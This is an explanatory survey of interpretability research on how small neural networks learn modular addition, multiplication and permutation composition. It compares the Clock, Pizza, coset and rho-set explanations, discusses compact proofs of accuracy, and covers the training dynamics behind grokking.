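To see why, we can call the angle inside the ReLU θ, so the second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). Expanding it gives a cosine part, which integrates to ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), and a sine part, which cancels because ReLU[cos θ] is the same at θ and −θ. The output phase must be doubled because, with a phase of φ, the same calculation would produce a wave at half the angle of the sum.

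Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The neuron's phase determines its rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. The absolute-value formula is the same calculation with only eight neurons, at phases 45° apart.

Yip and colleagues also derived a limit on the error of this estimate from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The limit is 48–70%, depending on the frequency, which is low enough to show that the explanation captures something about the weights. But it is about ten times the actual error of 3–5%, or more, and Yip and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the neurons' errors cancel.

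Many networks show this pattern, but not all. Of 151 networks with different random seeds, 100 had the same main frequency in the input and output of every neuron. In 78 of these 100, the output phase was also close to double the input phase at every key frequency. The sum was within 10% of the integral for 82% of the key frequencies in the 100 networks.

One result complicates the labels. Fitted to the complete logits of the main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though this network's attention cannot multiply. The cause is a smaller second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

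−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

When two inputs are nearly opposite, w(a − b) is close to 180° and −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1. The term therefore raises the right answer's logit where the Pizza's own score is close to zero. If the term is half as strong as the Pizza score, the combined factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for all pairs, instead of ranging from 0 to 1. The final logits then look much like a Clock's, so they can be unreliable evidence of the method that produced them.

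Zhong and colleagues found extra circles that follow the same formula and called them "accompanying pizzas". In their network, these circles contributed little and reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the circles help early in training and that weight decay then prunes them. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2, which might be why more of the correction survived.

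### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. The Clock and the Pizza are a problem for it because they are different algorithms for the same task. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may have to interpret every network from scratch. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all carry out one abstract algorithm, the "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem".

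The original theorem breaks a large modulus into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and 13. The numbers that leave remainder 3 on division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. From 0 to 90, only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

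A prime modulus such as 59 can't be divided in this way, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with sets of numbers that are close together on a circle. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it 17 × 7 = 119 positions around the 59-position circle, which is two full turns and one extra step. Numbers that differ by 7 are therefore neighbours, and 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 form an "approximate coset" around 0. In general, if a step of d moves a number one position along the circle, an approximate coset around c is a set of the form

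{c − md, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + nd}

In the abstract algorithm, the neurons at each frequency raise the scores of an approximate coset, which contains the right answer and its neighbours at that frequency. These neighbours differ between frequencies, so only the right answer scores highly at all of them. In the modulo-113 network, for instance, a candidate 8 away from the right answer is its neighbour at frequency 14 but almost opposite it at frequency 35.

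McCracken and colleagues prove that relatively few frequencies are enough. They assume that a network picks its frequencies at random and adds up equally weighted Clock scores. For modulus P, suppose the number of frequencies exceeds

(2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Then, with a probability of at least ρ, the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by more than δ times the number of frequencies. For modulus 113, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. A modulus 100 times as large needs only eight, because the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

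The number of frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings instead use every available frequency. For instance, He and colleagues' modulo-23 network used all 11. Adding a layer or learned embeddings sharply reduces the number, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

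They tested the account in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, across many training settings. For each neuron, they replaced the input to its ReLU with a fitted formula. In MLPs, the formula needed only waves in a and waves in b, and accuracy usually stayed at 100%. The same was true of the first layer of transformers, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. With modulus 66, which has several factors, networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

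This is good evidence that many networks solve the task with a few waves. The claim about approximate cosets adds less than it seems to because, as stated in the paper's proof, every neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies the definition. In the paper's account, "very different" Pizza and Clock circuits can also carry out the same abstract algorithm, and the universality is at a more abstract level than in earlier work.

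The proposal mostly moves the disagreement to a more abstract level. It leaves open whether attention or the ReLU neurons produce the wave in a + b, which was the original distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. That distinction matters in practice because when each network is reduced to one circle, the Pizza fails at particular values of a − b, while the Clock's accuracy doesn't depend on a − b. The abstract algorithm doesn't predict this.

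### Whether the circuits themselves differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the circuits are nearly the same at the lower level too. They examined a Pizza and a Clock network released by Zhong and colleagues, looking at the inputs to the ReLU neurons at one frequency in each. In both networks, these inputs placed the pairs of numbers throughout a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. If attention had already done the Clock's multiplication, every pair would have been on the edge of a circle, at the position of its sum.

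Their theorem describes when this happens. Suppose each neuron receives

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The inputs to the group form the Pizza's disc if φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the positions of a and b separate. Neither case produces the Clock's circle.

To see which case is typical, the team trained 703 networks of each architecture. In both transformer architectures, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were nearly equal, as neurons do when their phases match. The statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer was only 0.02–0.03. Both were about 0.2 away from MLPs that receive the two input vectors side by side instead of added together.

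These side-by-side MLPs reveal a weakness in Zhong and colleagues' measurements. They have no attention, so they can't multiply in the way the Clock requires, yet they have low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, like a Clock. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) helps explain this by proving that if φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and random, and each neuron writes a wave with phase φ₁ + φ₂, the network's chance of adding correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. On average, the influence of a − b disappears and the Clock's score remains. High distance irrelevance can therefore come from unequal phases, so it does not establish that attention multiplied anything.

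The evidence that the two transformers are the same is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found statistically significant differences between them on every measure, including a large distance of 0.78 in gradient symmetry. They also report that some first-layer neurons in full-attention networks respond partly to a wave in a + b, which suggests that attention does some of the multiplying. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that two of the four heads in their modulo-113 network supplied products at two of the five frequencies.

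The evidence fits a mixture of the Clock and the Pizza better than either a strict division between them or a single circuit. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that a network could run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that the two are "not distinct", but also that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits.

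Researchers have not settled on one description. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still calls the mechanisms qualitatively different. Its main result is that a network with one neuron need not settle on a single frequency when it learns modular addition. The unifying accounts assume one frequency per neuron. Training does not guarantee this in general, so the assumption rests on measurements of larger networks.

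### How the learning rule changes the circuit

*Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, holds the architecture fixed and varies the learning rule, which consists of the method that computes a learning signal for each neuron and the optimizer that turns those signals into weight changes. The main network adds modulo 31 and has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. Under the standard rule, backpropagation with the Adam optimizer, the network used the equivalent of about 154 neurons in the first layer, as estimated from how evenly the outgoing weights were spread. About 84 neurons were nearly unused.

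The researchers then rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron. The effective number of neurons rose to 254, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The number rose because weight decay shrinks neurons whose learning signals are relatively weak, and the rescaling made all the signals equal. Adjusting only the weight decay of each neuron spread the computation just as widely. Switching to equal signals after the network had grokked also spread the computation, mostly within 300 passes through the training data.

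When the researchers removed neurons in the most damaging order, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the concentrated network and 61 in the spread-out one. But the concentrated network was quicker to fine-tune, learning subtraction in 640 passes, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out network and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. Its unused neurons accounted for about two-thirds of its advantage over the spread-out network.

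The study concludes that the learning rule determines the circuit's size but not its algorithm. Under some rules, such as one that uses only the sign of each gradient, networks memorized the training data without generalizing. All the rules that led to grokking gave a distance irrelevance of 0.976–0.990, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula barely improved the fit. This is strong evidence against the Pizza, but it doesn't establish the Clock, because networks that receive their inputs side by side, as these do, can produce Clock-like measurements without the Clock's multiplication. The Clock formula also explained only 57% of the variance in the logits under the standard rule and 42% with equal signals, even though the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair.

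## Permutations and modular multiplication: competing explanations of the same networks

Modular addition belongs to a wider family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, where the bracketing of a longer combination makes no difference, one element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five items form another. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine these permutations and reached different conclusions about how it works.

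### Permutations of three items

Three items have six permutations: leaving everything in place, three swaps and two rotations. Combining two permutations means doing one and then the other, and by convention ab means doing b first. If b swaps positions 2 and 3 and a swaps positions 1 and 2, then ab moves the item in position 1 to position 2, the item in 2 to 3, and the item in 3 to 1. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order rotates the items the other way, so order matters, unlike in addition.

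A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Among the permutations of three items, the one that leaves everything in place and the one that swaps positions 1 and 2 form a subgroup, since combining them never produces any other permutation. Both leave position 3 alone. A coset is the set made by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed permutation. If the fixed permutation comes last, the cosets of this subgroup are the three pairs of permutations that send the item in position 3 to the same place. If it comes first, they are the three pairs that bring the same item to position 3. Knowing a permutation's coset therefore means knowing one of these two facts about it, depending on the order.

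Permutations can also be written as matrices. If the three positions are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. A representation is any assignment of matrices with this property, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. The simplest irreducible representation, apart from the one that gives every permutation the number 1, is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

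For five items, the counterpart of the triangle is a four-dimensional shape with five corners, all the same distance from each other. Each permutation of the items corresponds to a 4 × 4 matrix that rearranges the corners in the same way, and these matrices make up the "standard" representation.

### The matrix explanation

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine group elements by multiplying such matrices. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, their algorithm has three steps:

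1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give every candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If c is the right answer, ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the example with three items, the right answer scores 2, the three swaps score 0, and the other two candidates score −1. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and each key frequency is one irreducible representation.

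Their main network had separate embeddings for the left and right permutations, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and an output matrix. Its embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions for the entries of the standard representation's matrices and 1 for the sign. Of the neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign, and 2 were always off. The traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

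The evidence for the multiplication was less direct. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons came from ρ(ab), compared with 76.7% from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. But the network relied on that small part. Removing it raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from random guessing, while removing the larger parts changed nothing. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how ReLU neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

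They also found that, across 50 random seeds, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. Another four-dimensional representation, "standard-sign", which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign, was much less common, even though it performs better for the same total size of weights. The team had no explanation for this. They concluded that networks share a family of circuits, but that which of these a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary. This supports only a weak form of the universality hypothesis.

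### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and examined the input to each neuron's ReLU. This input is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on the left permutation and one on the right. Each number took only a few distinct values, and the permutations that shared a value formed a coset.

Their main example is a neuron that uses two subgroups, H₁ (the permutations that leave the item in position 1 where it is) and H₅ (those that do the same for position 5). The left permutation moves the item in position k to position 1, and the left number depends only on k. The right permutation moves the item in position 5 to position m, and the right number depends only on m.

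| Value of k or m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left number, from k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right number, from m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The right permutation acts first and moves the item in position 5 to position m. The left permutation then moves that item to position 1 only if m = k. The two numbers add up to 2(m − k), which is zero only when m = k. Suppose the right permutation moves the item in position 5 to position 4. If the left permutation moves the item in position 4 to position 1, the numbers are −2 and 2, and they cancel. If it moves the item in position 2 to position 1 instead, both numbers are 2, and the neuron is active.

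An active neuron therefore means that the combined permutation does not send position 5 to position 1. An inactive neuron is ambiguous, because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. A second neuron with the opposite signs is active when the first neuron's sum is negative, so the pair's total activity is 2|m − k|. Through the output weights, this activity lowers the scores of the 24 answers that send 5 to 1 relative to the other 96. With neurons for all 25 combinations of a starting and a final position, the network can rule out every wrong answer, because each one sends at least one item to the wrong place.

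Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. To match neurons with subgroups, they tried every subgroup (156 for five items and 1,455 for six) and measured how much a neuron's input varied within the subgroup's cosets, relative to the input's total variance. For most neurons, the ratio was below one in a million. Removing the neurons that were not concentrated on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

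"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, and argued that cosets also explain most of the earlier evidence. For the standard representation, this is easy to check. The trace of a standard matrix equals the number of items that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The permutation abc⁻¹ leaves one item in place for every position that ab and c send to the same destination, and each such match is a coset that ab and c share. The trace in the matrix algorithm therefore equals the number of shared cosets minus one, so logits that follow it support both explanations equally.

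### Vectors that a representation rearranges

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. They call a set of vectors a ρ-set if every matrix of the representation ρ only rearranges the vectors in it. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for permutations of three items. For the standard representation of permutations of five items, the smallest ρ-set is the five corners b₁ to b₅. A permutation that sends position 5 to position 1 turns b₅ into b₁.

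In the networks that fit their account, every neuron belongs to a pair of vectors, bᵢ and bⱼ, and tests whether the combined permutation sends position j to position i. Its input is

a · bₖ − a · bₘ

where k and m are defined as before, but for positions i and j, and a is a fixed vector. The H₁ and H₅ neuron has this form if the products of a with the five corners are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Wu and colleagues' most important finding is that a is the same for all the neurons in a circuit. The coset explanation leaves the numbers for each neuron open, while the ρ-set explanation says they all come from one list.

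The shared list makes it possible to calculate the combined effect of 25 such neurons. Changing the inputs changes which neuron has which activity, but the activities are always the positive differences between numbers on the list. With the numbers above, these add up to 40. If the corners have length 1, each neuron subtracts its activity from the scores of the answers that send j to i and adds a quarter of it to all the others. No active neuron subtracts from the right answer, which scores 40/4 = 10. At least one active neuron subtracts from each wrong answer. Even the least active of these neurons has an activity of 2, which lowers the wrong answer's score by 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 relative to the right answer's. No wrong answer can therefore score more than 7.5, whichever two permutations the network combines.

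These scores do not exactly match the traces in the matrix algorithm. Answers that differ from the right one by a single swap all have the same trace, but their scores in this circuit range from 0 to 7.5. This mismatch may be part of why the traces left 15% of the variance in Chughtai and colleagues' logits unexplained.

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights fit the ρ-set form exactly when they both use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Both earlier teams were therefore right about individual neurons, but they lacked an account of how the neurons work together.

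The number of neurons a circuit needs also helps explain which representations networks learn most often. A full circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set, so the standard representation, with five vectors, needs 5² = 25. The standard-sign representation reverses the vectors for odd permutations, so its smallest ρ-set contains the five corners and their opposites, and its circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned, has a smallest set of 20 and would need 400 neurons, but the network has only 128. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by set size, smallest first, gives the order of how often networks learn them. The middle of this ranking is weak evidence, because Chughtai and colleagues describe standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations as about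 equally common.

Later theory supports part of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The neuron's weights also take the simple form that Wu and colleagues observed, in which two vectors replace a full matrix of coefficients. The proof covers networks that square their inputs and train on the complete table, so it does not address grokking. Researchers still have to train a network to find out which representations it selects (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

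### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a small network on every input always proves its accuracy. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because many inputs no longer need separate checks. However, the shorter proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

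Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how the networks work to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. A proof that used more of the explanation took 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. The main obstacle was unexplained noise in the weights. The noise is small in practice, but the proofs have to assume the worst case at each step, so the possible error grows quickly.

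For permutations, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the idealized network's margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong one. In an exact ρ-set network the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, use the weights to calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones.
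4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right, and their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation produces an idealized network far from the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy drops towards zero.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and compared three proofs:

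| Proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The ρ-set proof guaranteed close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest, which gives the average of 50.4%. In 45 networks, the team found departures from their explanation: either the vector a differed between neurons, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The networks in which a varied also had higher losses and larger weights, so training may have left them with a worse solution. The explanation fit a smaller share of the networks trained on another group, the 60 even permutations of five items, where 78% showed such departures.

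The 0.75 seconds do not include finding the explanation, so the time saved is less impressive than it looks. The team ran an automated search several times for each network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee. The stronger argument for the method is that it exposed a gap in the team's understanding. All 100 networks had neurons that used single representations and were constant on cosets, so all of them were explained by the standards of the earlier studies. Until the proofs failed, the team did not realize that they didn't understand about half of the networks.

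The 0% guarantee does not refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues warn that although a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a vacuous one is not strong evidence against it, because whoever translated the informal explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The coset explanation also doesn't specify the numbers that a neuron assigns to each coset, so the proof had to assume unfavourable ones. The result shows that the explanation is incomplete, but everything it says about cosets could still be true.

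### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues had not relied on observation alone. They made specific changes to their networks and checked that accuracy responded as the coset explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated the changes on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the single element 0, so a network can't use exact cosets to add. (The approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues propose for modular addition are a looser idea.) The results were similar anyway:

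| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.7% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83% |

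Stander and colleagues emphasized that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss by a factor of several million. They considered this strange, and the matrix explanation did not predict it. But the same replacement also lowered the loss in the addition networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this with the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. In their circuits, the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving only the |x|/2 terms, so replacing ReLU with |x| roughly doubles the useful signal.

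A different outcome in any of these experiments would have counted strongly against the coset explanation. The actual outcomes support it only weakly, because a network with a different algorithm also produces them. An intervention can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results for it.

### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

Both teams studying permutations could see the structure whose interpretation they disputed, but researchers studying modular multiplication at first saw hardly any structure. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The networks that learned addition used a few frequencies, as expected, while those that learned multiplication used all frequencies about equally. The team did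 not try to write down an algorithm for multiplication.

In one of their experiments, they froze the inner layers of a network that had learned multiplication and trained new embeddings around them. The network then learned addition faster, and inner layers from an addition network likewise sped up learning multiplication. Frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two tasks. This would be expected if the networks combine their inputs in a similar way but arrange the numbers differently.

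As mentioned earlier, multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents, so the useful arrangement is by exponent. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers except 0:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

When a number is written as a power of 3 modulo 7, the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵ modulo 7, their product can be found by adding the exponents, which gives 9, or 3 modulo 6. The product is therefore 3³, which is 6 modulo 7, the same result as reducing 4 × 5 = 20 directly. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 7 is thus equivalent to addition modulo 6, with the numbers reordered by their discrete logarithms.

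Modulo 113, the order begins 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40, 7. A smooth wave along this sequence looks like noise when the numbers are back in their usual order, and the Fourier transform then needs many frequencies to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* compares the two orders in a single transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113:

| Measure | Usual order | Order by exponent |
|---|---|---|
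| Key frequencies in the embeddings | 0 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient of the embeddings' frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. At frequency 56 the wave alternates between 1 and −1, so its value shows whether the exponent is even or odd, much as the sign of a permutation shows whether the permutation is even or odd.

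The study found the same sparse pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies, and in about 80% of random seeds for modulus 113. However, it only describes the embeddings and neurons, and reports no ablations or other interventions. It gives good evidence that the network arranges numbers by exponent, but weaker evidence that the network then combines them as the Clock algorithm does. The Pizza algorithm could also add exponents, and the study does not test for it.

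Reordering was also not new. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had used discrete logarithms to construct exact weights for a two-layer network that multiplies, and found that trained networks became periodic in the same order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* wrongly describes that study as having looked only at the usual order, but it does newly show the sparse pattern in a ReLU transformer and that the dense spectrum results from the chosen order.

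A basis is a set of functions, such as waves, used to describe a network, and the same weights can look simple in one basis and complicated in another. A dense spectrum may therefore mean that the network has no simple structure or that the researcher picked the wrong basis. The group behind the task suggests which basis to try: waves in the number for addition, waves in the exponent for multiplication, and the entries of irreducible matrices for permutations. This also limits the researcher's freedom to search for a tidy result. Someone who could try every order of 112 numbers could probably find one that makes a random network look tidy, but the discrete logarithm follows from the task, and using a base other than 3 only renames the frequencies.

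For many operations, nobody knows a suitable basis. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes that networks generalize perfectly on operations of the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b))

which become addition once each input and the answer have new labels, and that they fail on others. Experiments support this, but there is no proof. In Furuta and colleagues' experiments, (a + b)² needed only 30% of the table to grok. The expression a² + ab + b², which has no obvious relabelling of this kind, needed 80%, which suggests a difference in difficulty more than a strict boundary. They found no sparse pattern in the embeddings for that expression, but they looked for it only with the numbers in their usual order.

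## What changes inside the network while test accuracy stays flat

Once researchers know which algorithm a trained network uses, they can look for it in earlier versions of the same network. Nanda and colleagues did this with their modulo-113 transformer, which ends up using the Clock algorithm at five key frequencies and generalizes around epoch 10,000. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, which for this network is a single training step.)

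### Restricted and excluded loss

The team based two measures on the ablations they had performed on the finished network's logits, and calculated them throughout training:

- For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. This loss is low if the Clock algorithm's share of the logits gives good answers by itself.
- For the excluded loss, they deleted the key frequencies, kept everything else and tested the network on its training pairs. This loss is low if the network can fit the training data without the Clock algorithm.

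Deleting a few frequencies should do little damage to a memorized table, which is spread over many frequencies, but it disables the Clock algorithm.

### The three phases

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
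| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorization, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. The excluded loss then rises for thousands of epochs while the training loss stays flat, so the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies to fit the same pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls in this period, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. In the cleanup phase, the weights shrink much faster and the network loses most of what remains of the memorized solution.

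Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase because the network adds the outputs of both mechanisms. Both point to the right answer on training pairs, but on test pairs the memorizing weights still produce logits unrelated to the right answer. Suppose that on one test pair they put a wrong answer ahead by 6, while the Clock algorithm puts the right one ahead by 2. The network gets the pair wrong, and still does when the leads have changed to 5 and 3. It gets the pair right only once the Clock algorithm's lead is larger.

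In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) describe the general case, in which the network gets each test example right once the learned structure reaches the strength that example requires. Test accuracy is the share of examples for which the structure is strong enough. If most examples require about the same strength, smooth growth inside the network produces a sudden rise in accuracy.

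The suddenness of grokking and its delay are separate phenomena. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. Its loss dropped abruptly several times as it learned different digits of the answer, but training and test loss fell together because it had almost no chance to memorize examples. When the team limited the training data to 700 examples, the two losses separated and the network grokked.

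### Measures that depend on hindsight

Restricted and excluded loss show that the network was making progress, but they could not have predicted when it would grok. Calculating them requires the key frequencies, which the team took from the finished network. The key frequencies differ between random seeds, so those from one run can't be used for the next.

One variant doesn't require the finished network. It deletes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss. But someone still has to know that networks solve this task with waves, and there is no known value of this loss at which test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues' five main runs all finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The team acknowledges that it can't predict the transition.

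### Extracting the algorithm before the network generalizes

A more recent experiment suggests that parts of the algorithm exist even earlier. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. Each neuron has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the candidate answers. After training, all three sets are waves of the same frequency in most neurons, and the phase of the wave for the answers is the sum of the two input phases.

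Swaroop recorded only the main frequency and the three phases of each neuron, and built a new network from them. The new network has square waves (which alternate between 1 and −1) as input weights and cosines as output weights, all of the same height. The average results over 15 random seeds were:

| Source of the phases | Original accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
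| Clean labels, when training accuracy first reached 99% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, at the end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The first row is better evidence about grokking because its networks went on to generalize. The second row's result is more striking, but its networks never grokked. Rebuilding a network from random weights gave only about 1% accuracy, the same as guessing, so the information must come from the trained weights.

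However, the rebuilding also contributes a lot to the accuracy, because it gives every neuron a clean wave and equal influence. When Swaroop kept the heights and biases that the networks had learned, accuracy at the early stage was only 37–63%. The method also failed on networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, even though these networks generalize.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network has already encoded while memorizing. This seems to conflict with the excluded loss, which indicates that the modulo-113 network doesn't need its key frequencies during memorization. Both results can be right, because extraction measures what information the weights contain, as a probe does, while the excluded loss measures what the network relies on. The networks trained on wrong labels also show that having useful phases doesn't guarantee grokking later.

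### Circuit efficiency

None of this explains why a network would abandon a solution that already fits its training data. An influential answer comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Even with perfect training accuracy, a network can reduce its loss by making its logits larger, since this makes its right answers more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. In total, training minimizes

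cross-entropy loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where the cross-entropy loss is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, θ is the list of all weights and α is the strength of the weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, the network can lower the total by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

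A delay occurs only if the generalizing circuit is also slower to learn. The team checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that generalizes and one that doesn't, in which training adjusted only how strongly each was used. The test loss fell late when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. It never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables were learned equally fast.

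The theory predicts that a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example, while a general rule needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. There should therefore be a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient. The team measured the size of the weights needed for memorizing in networks trained on random labels, and for the rule in networks that had generalized. On average, both behaved as predicted, although the results varied a lot between seeds.

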